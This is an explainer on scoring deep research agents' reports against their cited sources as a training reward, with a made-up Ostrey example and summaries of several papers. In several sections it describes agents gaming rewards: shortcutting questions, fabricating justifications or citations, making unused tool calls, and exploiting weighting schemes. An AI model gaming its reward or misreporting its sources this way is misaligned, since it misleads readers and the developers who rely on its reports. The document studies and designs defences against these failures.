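# Checking a report's claims against the pages its writer retrieved, as a training reward

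## How a report is checked against its sources during training

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads the results and writes a cited answer, often several pages long. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) uses the term both for systems that give a concise answer to an objective question and for systems that write a structured report on an open one. Readers can check a report by following its citations, and developers can automate this check during training. A program splits each report into claims, compares each claim with the stored text of the page it cites, and converts the results into a reward, a number that reinforcement learning trains the model to increase.

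### The agent and its log

The agent writes out some reasoning, calls a tool, receives text, and repeats this until it produces an answer. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents three tools: a search tool that returns titles, addresses and snippets, an open tool that returns the first 10,000 characters of a page, and a find tool that returns the text around a keyword. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small open model to write long reports, added a search that returns paragraphs from scientific papers.

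The tool log records every search and page fetch in one such run, with the text that came back. A checker that works from the log doesn't need to fetch pages again, and it compares each claim with the text the agent retrieved, even if the live page has since changed. But the log contains only what the tools returned. If the open tool stops at 10,000 characters, a figure further down the page appears in the log only if a snippet or keyword search returns it. Otherwise, a report could state the figure correctly, for instance from the model's memory, with nothing in the log to support it.

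### Six claims and five citations

In a made-up example, someone asks an agent how free buses have worked out in the town of Ostrey. The agent fetches four pages, which the log stores as P1 to P4, and writes a report of six paragraphs with one claim in each.

| | Claim in the report | Citation | Stored text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ostrey abolished bus fares on 1 March 2023. | P1 | Council notice with the same date | Fully supported |
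| 2 | Passengers made 4.1 million trips in the first year, up from 3.2 million the year before. | P2 | Bus operator's annual report with both figures | Fully supported |
| 3 | The scheme cost €6 million in its first year, and parking charges covered half of that. | P3 | News article with the cost, and nothing about parking charges | Partly supported |
| 4 | Car traffic in the town centre fell by 8 percent. | P4 | History of the bus depot | Not supported: irrelevant page |
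| 5 | Two neighbouring towns have voted to copy the scheme. | None | No page in the log mentions other towns | Needs a citation and has none |
| 6 | In a survey, 71 percent of residents wanted the scheme to continue. | P9 | No such entry, and no page in the log mentions a survey | Invented identifier |

The first step is to split a report into claims, which is harder than the layout of this report suggests. Claim 3 contains two facts, the cost and the source of the money. A checker that separated them would find one supported claim and one unsupported claim, where the table has a single partially supported one. Some sentences don't need checking. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level research reports, sorts the claims it extracts into six types and verifies only three. The other three cover structural, internal and otherwise unverifiable statements.

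Next the checker pairs each claim with its citation. Claim 5 has none, and the obvious response is to mark it down. *DEER* tries harder, and looks elsewhere in the report for a source that could bear out an uncited claim. Zhang and colleagues loosen the pairing in a different way: they pool the stored text of all the pages an answer cites and hand the whole pool to the judge model, so a statement can pass on the strength of a page that the agent cited for something else. (They take at most 20 cited addresses per answer, to stop the agent from winning by citing everything.)

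Ordinary code does the lookup by searching the log for the identifier or web address given in the report. It finds no match for claim 6, so no language model is needed to judge that claim.

For the remaining claims, 1 to 4, a verifier has to compare the claim with the stored page and return a verdict, and the details of its instructions matter a good deal. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares reports with one another, instructs its judge to preserve conditions, dates and denominators, to count a source that supports only one component of a claim as partial support, and not to rely on its own memory. The judge gives each citation one of five labels: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material or not cited. Claims 4 and 6 would probably both be labelled "insufficient material", since the prompt reserves "not cited" for claims without any citation and treats a failed fetch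 as missing evidence. A developer training a model may well want to keep them apart, because a citation to the wrong page could be a slip, whereas P9 is a fabrication.

Finally, the program combines the verdicts into one number. The designer has to decide whether to divide by the six claims or the five citations, whether claim 3 earns half credit or none, and whether claim 6 should carry a larger penalty than claim 4. These choices affect what the model learns, because it is trained to increase the resulting score.

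### From scores to an update

A score by itself changes nothing in the model. The usual way to make use of it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Zhang and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both train with variants of it. The policy, meaning the model in training, attempts the same question several times (eight times in the runs of Zhang and colleagues). Each complete attempt, or rollout, receives a score $R_i$, and the algorithm converts that score into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group of $G$ attempts:

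$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose four reports on one question score 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.23, so the advantages are roughly 1.71, −0.43, −0.43 and −0.85. The update then makes the tokens (word fragments) of the first rollout more likely and those of the other three less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far from its value when the policy wrote the rollouts. The transcript also contains retrieved web text, which both teams mask out so that the policy trains only on what it wrote.

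Each rollout gets a single advantage, which applies to everything in it. If a report with nineteen sound claims and one invented claim scores above its group's average, the invented claim is reinforced as much as the others. The policy learns to drop invented claims only because, over many groups, reports that contain them tend to score lower than reports that don't. Reports are compared only within their group, so when all the reports on a question score the same, every advantage has a numerator of zero and the policy learns nothing from that question, however bad the reports are.

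### What a final-answer reward misses

Most reinforcement learning for search agents has used a much simpler score than a claim check. Developers build questions with a short known answer, and the outcome reward is 1 if the agent's final answer matches it and 0 otherwise. The questions are usually "multi-hop", meaning the agent has to find a chain of linked facts to reach the answer.

Zhang and colleagues object that an agent can earn the full reward of 1 without solving the question. It may use only a few of the hops and ignore the question's other constraints, or it may hallucinate and happen to reach the right answer. Under GRPO, either rollout gets the same advantage as one in the same group where the agent established every hop from a page it had read.

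In one case from the same work, an agent trained on outcome rewards reached the right answer by a shortcut. The question asked which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The clues led to the road from a charity that raises money for three health organisations, through a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse", a city famous for stone buildings, a bus depot and a highway. The agent worked backwards from the last clue. It found that the Thousand Islands Parkway in Ontario had been transferred to the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, briefly considered Ottawa as the city (the correct city is Kingston), and answered without having identified the charity, the hospital or the city.

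The agent skipped steps here, but its final explanation contains no obvious inventions. It consists of a few statements about the road, each with a citation. If the cited pages support those statements, a check of the report's claims would also find nothing wrong. A claim-check reward can therefore catch a hallucinated hop, but catching an ignored one requires someone to specify what the answer should have covered. Zhang and colleagues do this with a list of required facts for each question.

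Training probably favours the shortcut partly because of the length limit, even though a thorough answer earns the same reward of 1. In these runs, a rollout that exceeds its budget of tokens or tool calls scores 0, so searching thoroughly is riskier than guessing. Under outcome-only training, the number of tool calls fell, recovered slightly and then kept falling. On a set of questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, that all the compared agents had answered correctly, the 30-billion-parameter agent cited 3.8 pages per answer before reinforcement learning and 3.5 after it. The number of required facts that its citations supported fell from 6.2 to 5.3, out of about ten. These drops are modest, but the outcome reward could not reflect them because it was already at its maximum for every one of those answers.

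Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards alone raised the same agent's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.2 to 16.0 percent at the context length used in training, 64,000 tokens. At twice that length, it lowered accuracy from 20.5 to 18.9 percent. At both model sizes that Zhang and colleagues tried, outcome-only training lowered accuracy at the longer length on two of four benchmarks and raised it a little on the other two. The declines fit their diagnosis that the policy has learned to stop early.

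*MedAgent-R1* (2026) studied agents that retrieve evidence for medical questions. The rate of fabricated justifications rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percent during training that rewarded only the outcome. When the reward also required the justification to pass a faithfulness check, the rate fell to 4.7 percent with no loss of accuracy. The check used an entailment model (a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another), which can miss misleading emphasis or a dropped caveat, so the true rate of unfaithful justifications could be higher.

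*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also found that, in small reasoning models, GRPO with outcome rewards alone worsened hallucination in the reasoning behind correct answers. *FaithRL* (2026) attributes this kind of problem to the use of a single final score, which reinforces wrong steps that precede a right answer and punishes valid steps when something later goes wrong. Agents with search tools have a further problem, which *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls tool-call hacking. The effect of running code is visible, but it is hard to observe whether a fetched page influenced an agent's reasoning, and agents trained on format and outcome rewards drift towards making tool calls whose results they mostly don't use.

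Much of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. *MedAgent-R1* used models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and leaves behaviour above 70 billion untested, while *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* acknowledges that larger models may hallucinate and game rewards in other ways. The arithmetic argument doesn't depend on model size, because a binary reward gives every correct answer the same score, but how often a large model would exploit this has to be tested.

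Long reports usually have no short reference answer to match. Shao and colleagues argue that training on short questions does not extend to realistic long-form work, and they note that the open deep research models they compared theirs with produced no citations. Zhang and colleagues report a partial counterexample, in which outcome-only training on short questions raised their larger model's score on DeepResearch Bench, a set of report-writing tasks, from 37.5 to 39.3. But the judge graded comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, not whether the reports agreed with their sources.

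### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

A report is faithful if its claims agree with the sources it cites, and factually accurate if they agree with the world. In the Ostrey report, suppose the bus operator misprinted its passenger numbers and the real total was 3.4 million. Claim 2 would then be false, but still faithful. Traffic may really have fallen by 8 percent, as claim 4 says, but the claim is unfaithful because its source, a history of the bus depot, gives no evidence for it.

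Evaluators measure factual accuracy and citation support differently. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) measures accuracy with a checker that uses its own search tools to test a report's main statements against outside sources and marks each one right, wrong or unknown. *CompareDR* requires two verdicts on the same claim. The citation verdict may use only the source the report cited, while the fact verdict may use all the evidence collected. A check against the tool log alone can produce only the citation verdict.

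Even a claim that passes both tests can be useless. One of Zhang and colleagues' outcome-trained agents had to name the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped with research for a novel. The journalist was Godfrey Blunden, an Australian. After 37 rounds the agent gave up on the chain of clues, settled on the columnist David Ignatius and cited his Wikipedia entry for the true statement that he is an American journalist and novelist.

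Some authors also use "faithful" to mean that the evidence influenced the answer. *MedAgent-R1* distinguishes this causal sense from grounding in the evidence and acknowledges that its reward can enforce only grounding. The same limit applies to any check that compares finished text with stored pages. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, prefer to audit the full research trajectory, because a flawed early plan can harm the research well before the agent starts writing the report.

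### Earlier work

The parts of the check are older than deep research agents. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT learned to answer questions using a text-based browser and to collect quotations, which made its answers easier for human raters to judge. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) was trained on human preferences to back its answers with verbatim quotes, though its developers warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be untrue. The step of splitting a text into claims comes from FActScore (2023), which broke generated biographies into atomic facts and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. ALCE, from the same year, used an entailment model to score citations for precision and recall. FActScore and ALCE automated the judgement for evaluation, and a claim-check reward uses automated judgement in training, where WebGPT and GopherCite had relied on people.

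### Three views of what to do with the verdicts

People who agree that rewarding only the final answer is insufficient disagree about what should replace it. Some would score every claim against the source it cites, because a citation implies that the source supports the claim, and the tool log is enough to test this. Others would give claim checks a supporting role in a rubric, a list of written criteria for the particular question, because a report can be faithful to its sources in every line and still omit most of what the reader asked for. A third group would check claims against independent evidence, because an agent rewarded for agreeing with its sources has little incentive to check whether they are right.

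Much of the dispute is about practical matters, such as how finely a program should split the text, how often verifiers err and in which direction, and whether it is feasible to compare long reports with full pages thousands of times. The check also needs a way to handle citations like P9 and pages that are out of date or contradict each other. A further question is whether training against the check makes the policy's reports more faithful or only better at passing it.

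## The view that every claim should be scored against its cited source

Scoring every claim lets a developer see which statement is wrong. Chen, Parker and colleagues give an example from their training data in *Thomson*, the August 2026 technical report on a family of models from the legal and news publisher Thomson Reuters. Several models summarised an English practice note on McKenzie friends, lay people who help someone conduct a court case without a lawyer. One summary stated that a court may let these helpers address it "in exceptional circumstances", a threshold the note does not set, and cited a law report the note never mentions. It scored 0.71, against 0.94 for a summary without these additions. Both summaries pointed out that an English note is of limited use for a question about Scottish courts, so a judge asked for one overall mark could easily have missed the difference.

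A claim check also needs no reference answer, only a report and its sources, so a developer can run it on any question. Good rubrics are harder to produce. For Thomson's own legal and tax evaluations, professionals who typically had more than ten years' experience wrote the questions and researched each one before writing its rubric. A language model can write rubrics more cheaply, but Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *DEEPRUBRIC* that a model working from the question alone may leave out important aspects or include poorly supported criteria. Even so, they give the rubric a weight of 0.5 and their per-claim citation score only 0.2. A rubric judge also can't reliably tell whether a statement is correct if it can't see the sources. For this reason Chen and colleagues use rubrics to grade the quality of legal reasoning and judge correctness with the rewards that have access to documents.

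Rewarding supported claims also gives the policy an incentive to put a usable source close to each claim, so a reader can follow the same citation that the verifier followed. A general reward for quality provides no particular incentive to cite sources this way.

Supporters also describe this kind of reward as "dense", meaning that it carries more information than a single right-or-wrong outcome. For this reason, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adds a citation score to a search agent's outcome reward. A judge model scores from 0 to 1 how fully the cited documents cover the steps needed to reach the answer, and deducts points for irrelevant citations so that the agent doesn't cite everything it found. The coverage score has a weight of 3 and the outcome a weight of 2. When all eight attempts at a hard question fail, they get the same outcome reward, so GRPO can't learn from it, but their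 citation scores will probably differ. Exact ties should be rare for a report with forty claims because so many scores are possible.

### Thomson's factuality reward

Chen and colleagues have published the fullest design for such a reward. They trained two open-weight Qwen models for professional work in law, tax and journalism. They used the factuality reward only for the smaller model, which has 35 billion parameters.

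A judge model first extracts the claims from whole paragraphs, with neighbouring sentences added to short paragraphs for context. In a single call, it finds the passages that make claims, rewrites them to make sense alone ("the scheme" might become "Ostrey's free bus scheme") and splits them into atomic claims. Extraction takes several calls per report, so it is done only once, and every reward that needs claims, such as one for relevance to the question, reuses the list.

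For each claim, the program then collects the documents cited in the same paragraph. A claim can pass because of a source cited for a neighbouring claim, but not because of one cited only in another paragraph. This is stricter than the method of Zhang and colleagues, who pool the pages cited anywhere in an answer. The program takes the documents from a cache, or fetches them live if they aren't cached. The evidence can therefore include documents that aren't in the tool log, so a policy could earn credit for citing a real document it never opened, provided the document supports the claim.

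If a paragraph has no citations, the program labels its claims "uncited" without calling a judge. A judge checks the other claims in batches, reading the evidence in chunks until it reaches a verdict of entailed, partial, irrelevant or contradicting. A claim that none of the evidence supports can also be labeled "uncited", and the published description doesn't clearly distinguish this case from "irrelevant". A second judge then looks for uncited and irrelevant claims that follow from verified ones and relabels them as entailed, a step that Chen and colleagues call claim propagation.

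The score is the average weight over the set of claims $C$, where $o(c)$ is the outcome for claim $c$:

$$\text{Factuality} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \varphi(o(c))$$

The weight $\varphi$ is 1 for an entailed claim, 0.5 for a partial one, 0.1 for an uncited one, 0.05 for an irrelevant one and 0 for one that the evidence contradicts. The report on free buses in Ostrey would score as follows.

| | Claim | Outcome | Weight |
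|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date on which fares ended | Entailed | 1 |
| 2 | Passenger numbers | Entailed | 1 |
| 3 | Cost, and the share covered by parking charges | Partial | 0.5 |
| 4 | Fall in traffic, citing a history of the bus depot | Irrelevant | 0.05 |
| 5 | Plans of neighbouring towns, with no citation | Uncited | 0.1 |
| 6 | Survey result, citing the non-existent P9 | Uncited | 0.1 |

The weights add up to 2.75, and dividing by six gives 0.46. Claim 6 counts as uncited here because P9 leads to no document, so the claim's paragraph has no evidence. Thomson's extractor would probably split claim 3 in two, but if the half about parking charges then counted as irrelevant, the score would only rise to 0.47.

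### Why a bad citation earns less than none

When Chen and colleagues use claim checks to evaluate finished models, they give full credit for entailed claims, half for partial ones and none for the rest. The Ostrey report would score 0.42 under this scheme. The weights of 0.1 and 0.05 are used only in training, to rank the policy's failures.

If an irrelevant citation earned as much as no citation, a policy could attach any page to an unsupported claim with no risk and some chance of a higher reward. Under Thomson's weights, an irrelevant citation earns 0.05 less than no citation. This penalty also serves readers, who can see at once that a claim has no source but have to open the cited page to discover that it is irrelevant.

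The deterrent is weak, though. If a citation has a probability $p$ of fully supporting the claim and is otherwise irrelevant, adding it pays on average when

$$p + 0.05\,(1-p) > 0.1$$

which is true once $p$ exceeds about 5 percent. A policy that picks pages at random should learn to stop, but one that has a page on roughly the right topic will do better by citing it and hoping. In the training run, uncited claims all but disappeared while irrelevant ones declined much more slowly. The difference is also small next to the whole score. In a report with forty claims, changing one from uncited to irrelevant lowers the average by about 0.001, and a judge's ordinary inconsistency could easily hide that.

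In the Ostrey example, the invented source in claim 6 earns 0.1, twice as much as the real but useless source in claim 4. If this were the only reward, a policy with no evidence would score higher by fabricating a reference than by citing the wrong page. The factuality reward therefore needs to be paired with a separate reward for citations that resolve to real documents, as in Thomson's training mixture.

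Other schemes score claims differently. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), an evaluation method, gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, so a bad citation cancels a good one. But it averages only over pairs of claims and sources, which leaves out uncited claims. As a training reward, it would teach a policy to leave its doubtful claims uncited. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research inside companies, counts uncited claims and claims with non-existent sources as unfactual. Shao and colleagues ask a judge whether an uncited claim needs a citation at all. Thomson's flat 0.1 has no such exception, so a sentence of common knowledge lowers the score of most reports unless the propagation step prevents it.

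### Credit for claims that follow from other claims

Chen and colleagues added propagation because they noticed that models often cite a source only the first time they make a claim. Without propagation, a model would have to repeat its citations in every paragraph, and a conclusion drawn from several well-sourced facts would receive almost no reward. A policy might then learn to list cited facts and avoid drawing conclusions from them.

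For each uncited or irrelevant claim, the second judge decides whether one or more verified claims imply it. Suppose the Ostrey report ends with an uncited paragraph stating that bus use rose by 28 percent. This follows from the two passenger totals in claim 2, so the judge promotes it, raising its weight from 0.1 to 1. None of claims 4, 5 and 6 follows from the other claims, so the score in the table stays the same.

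Suppose the last paragraph states that free travel attracted 900,000 extra trips. Claims 1 and 2 make this plausible but don't imply it, because the operator may also have opened new routes that year. A strict judge wouldn't promote the claim, but a lenient one would multiply its weight by ten, and the policy would get as much reward for a guess about causes as for a figure copied correctly from the annual report. Chen and colleagues promote any claim that is "reachable" from a verified one. If that includes chains of inference, the guess could in turn support a statement that other towns would gain passengers by abolishing fares.

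The problem is worse when the source contradicts the claim. If the annual report attributes the increase to new routes and the paragraph cites it, the first judge should label the causal claim as contradicting, which gives it a weight of 0 that propagation can't raise. If the paragraph cites nothing, the claim goes to the second judge, which decides from the list of verified claims and may not be given the passage about new routes. The policy could therefore get a higher reward for the same false claim by leaving out the citation.

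There is some evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale. The share of claims that passed by propagation shrank slightly during the small model's training, so the policy did not come to rely on it more. But that share doesn't measure how many of the promotions were mistaken. *DEER* has a safer procedure for uncited claims. It finds the source elsewhere in the report that ought to support the claim and checks the claim against it. This requires another comparison with a page, but the judge would be given the passage about new routes.

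### Rewarding more than one or two safe claims

A writer can also easily raise a report's average score by leaving claims out. Removing claims 4, 5 and 6 from the Ostrey report would raise its score from 0.46 to 0.83, which is a fair reward for removing unsupported statements. Then removing everything except the date fares ended would raise it to a perfect 1.

Chen and colleagues address this problem directly in a related document-grounding reward, for tasks in which the user supplies the documents. It uses the same extracted claims, and a judge labels each one as supported by the documents, contradicted by them, or not found in them. The reward penalizes contradictions more than claims the judge can't find. A logarithmic coverage term then adds credit for the number of grounded claims, with diminishing returns, so that a response can't score well by making only one or two easy claims.

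They don't print a formula, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) has a reward with a term of this shape. If $F$ of the $T$ claims in a response are factual, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(\text{better than a reference model's response})$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of the second and third terms, and a judge model decides the comparison in the third. Going from one factual claim to two raises the logarithm by 0.41, while going from twenty to twenty-one raises it by 0.05. A short answer has a lot to gain from another good claim and a long one has little, which limits the incentive to pad. The first term helps too: a single correct claim earns only 0.5, and twenty out of twenty earn 0.95.

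Thomson's factuality reward has no coverage term, so it relies on a separate completeness reward, which uses expert rubrics, to stop reports from shrinking. Even the most developed claim check therefore depends on someone specifying what a good report should contain.

Document grounding was part of reinforcement learning for both Thomson models, but the factuality reward was used only for the small one. To train the large model on claim checks, Chen and colleagues recorded research runs, had several models continue from the same point, and scored the continuations with a factuality judge. They discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.10 and trained the large model to prefer the better continuation in each remaining pair. The two summaries of the practice note are one such pair. This method allows a slower and more expensive judge because the scoring is done before training. The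 published results for the full claim-by-claim reward in reinforcement learning therefore come from the small model alone.

### Many verdicts, one number

The verifier produces a verdict for each claim, but the usual training algorithms don't use the verdicts individually. Chen and colleagues train with GSPO, which, like GRPO, assigns a single advantage to each rollout. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO with a reward on the final output assigns no credit within a rollout. The strongest argument for checking claims is that the check locates the error. This argument applies much more to a developer reading the verdicts than to the policy learning from their average.

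Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, sampled answers from small models that had passages to work from, and checked which sentences GRPO would make more likely if the reward were the share of supported sentences. Counting only sentences whose likelihood would change, GRPO would make 75.5 percent of the supported sentences that the model had written itself more likely. It would do the same for 58.8 percent of vacuous sentences, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

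One remedy is to train on shorter stretches of a run. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues applied the factuality reward only to the report-writing step, starting from a recorded state of the research. This meant that the earlier searches could not be penalized for an invented claim in the report. However, all the claims in the report still shared one advantage.

*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers an earlier, finer-grained remedy, which attaches rewards to particular tokens. The last token of a sentence received a positive reward if the cited passages entailed the sentence and a negative one otherwise, and the closing bracket of each citation received a reward for that citation's relevance. With reinforcement learning alone, this raised citation precision from 70.1 to 72.4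 percent on one set of questions with long answers and from 49.3 to 51.1 percent on another, compared with putting the sum of the same rewards on the answer's final token. Citation recall fell by half a point on the second set. The gains were larger when the model was first trained on the best of several sampled answers, chosen sentence by sentence.

Pham and colleagues made a similar comparison using GRPO. On three of four models, scoring each sentence separately led to a lower rate of unsupported sentences than scoring whole answers, counting only sentences the model had written itself. On the fourth, whole-answer scoring looked better, but the model trained that way had learned to decline 44 percent of the questions. Scoring by sentence didn't solve the separate problem of models copying their sources.

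In these experiments, models of at most 9 billion parameters wrote short answers from passages they were given. A deep research agent presents two further difficulties. Thomson's extractor rewrites claims so that they stand alone, so a program would have to trace each claim back to its original wording before it could reward those words. A false claim may also begin with a poor search or a careless summary many steps earlier, and a reward on the final sentence would not apply to that earlier step.

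## The view that claim checks should support a broader rubric

A claim check would give a perfect score to a reply about Ostrey's free buses that contained only the example report's first two claims, the date fares ended and the passenger totals. But the reader wouldn't learn what the scheme cost, whether people drove less, or whether free travel caused the extra trips.

A claim check can assess only what the agent wrote. Much of a report's quality depends on what it covers and how it reasons from one fact to the next, and a rubric can include criteria for both. Suppose a rubric for the Ostrey question has four equally weighted criteria: the report should give passenger numbers from before and after the change, state the cost and how the town pays it, describe the effect on car traffic, and consider other explanations for the rise in passengers. The two-claim reply meets one criterion and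 scores 0.25, while the six-claim report, despite its faults, meets three and scores 0.75.

Reasoning is harder than coverage to check against a page. Zhu and colleagues classify 41.6 percent of their criteria as "logical", meaning that they require a comparison, synthesis or conclusion. These criteria come with no supporting document. In one test, the task was to analyze several firms, which called for more than a list. The agent that Shao and colleagues trained picked out firms and gathered evidence on each in turn, while Zhu and colleagues' agent began with a general pattern and ended by sorting the firms into roles, such as platform builders and large-scale adopters. Zhu and colleagues chose the example, so it is weak evidence of which agent is better overall, but it illustrates how two reports with equally good citations could differ in usefulness.

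However, the Ostrey rubric has a serious weakness, because a judge that reads only the report can't tell which statements are unsupported. Part of the six-claim report's 0.75 comes from unsupported statements about parking charges and traffic. Developers who rely mainly on the rubric therefore still run a claim check alongside it.

### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric can check some facts itself if its criteria are specific. Shao and colleagues call a criterion "assertive" if it specifies what the report should contain, as in "mention benchmarks A and B", and "descriptive" if it only names a topic. An agent may satisfy a descriptive criterion with hallucinated facts. When a language model wrote criteria from the question alone, 22 percent were assertive, compared with 56 percent when it searched first.

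Their training method, reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics, starts with criteria of this second kind. Before training, a program runs a search on each question, and a language model writes criteria from the top ten results. These criteria apply throughout training.

At each training step, the policy writes eight reports on the question. Another model reads them side by side, along with the material the agent retrieved, and adds up to five criteria that distinguish the better reports from the worse ones. Positive criteria credit useful material that the existing rubric overlooks, and negative criteria penalize bad habits. A judge then gives each report $y$ a score $J_k(y)$ of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion $k$. With $w_k$ as the criterion's weight, the rubric score is

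$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k J_k(y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Afterwards, the program discards any added criterion on which all eight reports scored the same and keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those with the widest spread of scores. This suits GRPO, which learns from differences between the reports' scores.

Shao and colleagues tried the method on a single request for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a language model retrieved text to work from. Some of the responses contained Python code, which the initial rubric did not address. The added criteria penalized the code, and it became less common. Such negative criteria can also discourage a model from exploiting the citation reward, for instance by adding irrelevant statements with good citations.

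The judge reads only the final answer, though. If no criterion mentions a resident survey, the invented survey in the Ostrey report doesn't affect the rubric score.

### The citation reward in full

To catch such claims, Shao and colleagues add a citation reward. It uses a store that maps each citation identifier to a snippet of text the agent retrieved. A program extracts the report's claims and joins the snippets that each claim cites. Sources cited elsewhere don't count toward a claim, so this reward is stricter than Thomson's factuality reward, which pools sources at the paragraph level.

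For a claim $c$ with a citation, a judge gives a support score $r(c)$ of 1 if the snippets fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. It also gives a relevance score $p(c)$ of 1 or 0. For a claim without a citation, the judge decides whether it needs one, given the question and the whole report. The support score is 0 if the claim needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't. The relevance score is 1 in both cases, since the claim has no citation that could be irrelevant.

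Shao and colleagues call support "recall" and relevance "precision". Elsewhere those terms usually describe shares of a whole report's claims or citations, whereas here they are scores for a single claim. The program combines them into an F1 score, the harmonic mean:

$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}$$

If both scores are 0, $f(c)$ is 0. The final reward combines the average F1 over all claims, $\overline{F_1}$, with the share $V$ of distinct cited identifiers that exist in the store:

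$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,V$$

A report with no citations has a $V$ of 0. The six Ostrey claims would score as follows.

| | Claim | Support ("recall") | Relevance ("precision") | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date on which fares ended | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Passenger numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Cost, and the share covered by parking charges | 0.5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 4 | Fall in traffic, citing a history of the bus depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
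| 5 | Plans of neighbouring towns, with no citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Survey result, citing the non-existent P9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean F1 is 0.444. Four of the five cited identifiers exist in the store, so $V$ is 0.8, and the total is 0.6 × 0.444 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.587.

The relevance score barely affects this result. A claim with no support gets an F1 of 0 whether or not its source is relevant, and a source that supports a claim even partly should always count as relevant. If the judge is consistent, the formula therefore gives 1 for full support, two thirds for partial support and 0 for none.

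So a claim that needs a citation scores no lower with a bad one than with none. Claim 5 scores 0 now and would still score 0 if it cited an irrelevant page. But if that page were in the store and the report had not already cited it, $V$ would rise from 4/5 to 5/6 and the total from 0.587 to 0.6, so the policy would get a slightly higher reward for misleading the reader. Thomson's weights at least give an irrelevant citation a slightly lower score than no citation.

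Adding an irrelevant citation to a sentence that needs none, such as a transition or a summary of cited facts, would lower the sentence's F1 from 1 to 0.

### A reward used for a third of the run

Shao and colleagues gave the citation reward a small weight compared with the rubric, along with minor rewards for correct formatting and for making up to three searches. They turned the citation reward off after 650 steps of training because it had converged, no longer improved performance, and dramatically slowed the run by requiring many calls to a judge model. They compared training with and without it up to step 1,300 and found no reason to restore it.

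Much later, the policy's citations began to get worse. Shao and colleagues turned the citation reward back on at step 3,350 and kept it on until the run ended at step 4,000. The model's download page, rl-research's *DR Tulu-8B*, lists public releases from steps 1,000, 1,900 and 4,000. The first two came from the long stretch without a citation reward, so only the final release, from February 2026, includes training after the reward was turned back on.

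This history gives some support to using the check intermittently. The policy apparently kept its citation habits long after the reward stopped, so a developer could do much less judging. But the rubric did not preserve those habits indefinitely. Shao and colleagues don't report how large the decline was or test what caused it, and repeated search-tool failures during the run make the cause harder to identify. A developer who switches the check off would be wise to keep measuring citations on a sample of reports, since the rubric score may not reveal a decline.

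### How much weight the citations get

Zhu and colleagues chose a fixed mixture instead. Their total reward is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

They give the rubric the largest weight because they regard it as the main signal of how well the agent has synthesized its evidence. To make that signal reliable, they write the question after they have found the evidence. A language model splits a broad topic into narrower questions, retrieving documents for each one, until it has a tree of about 55 questions. It then merges some of the narrowest questions into one research task and derives about seven criteria from the same material, and a different model checks the result. The task should therefore ask for what the rubric tests, which is hard to guarantee when someone writes a rubric for an existing question.

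Under these weights, a single claim barely affects the total reward. In a report with forty claims, turning one from unsupported to fully supported raises the mean F1 by 0.025 and the total reward by 0.003. Fully meeting one more of seven equally weighted criteria raises the total by 0.071, about 24 times as much.

In the Ostrey example, this can reward an agent for making unsupported claims. Suppose a more careful agent drops claims 4, 5 and 6 and the statement about parking charges. Its citations are now perfect, but it meets only the criterion on passenger numbers and half of the one on cost, so its rubric score falls from 0.75 to 0.375. With Zhu and colleagues' weights for the rubric and citations, and Shao and colleagues' simpler citation score, the careful report scores 0.39 and the original 0.49. The citation weight would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.45 before the careful report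 scored higher.

Better criteria could also change how the reports rank. Zhu and colleagues attach supporting documents to each factual criterion, and the judge receives them when it scores the report. If those documents showed that traffic in Ostrey had fallen by 3 percent, the claim of 8 percent should get no credit. The original report would then score 0.37, just below the careful one. Unlike a claim check, which starts from the report, such a criterion starts from a fact in a document and tests whether the report contains it, so it can detect omissions as well as errors.

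Zhu and colleagues tested this by changing three to five facts in each of 750 reports. The original scored higher than the altered version in 93.9 percent of pairs under their rubrics, compared with 86.8 percent under rubrics written from the question and search results. A single false detail in a report, on a matter the rubric doesn't cover, would probably be much harder to catch.

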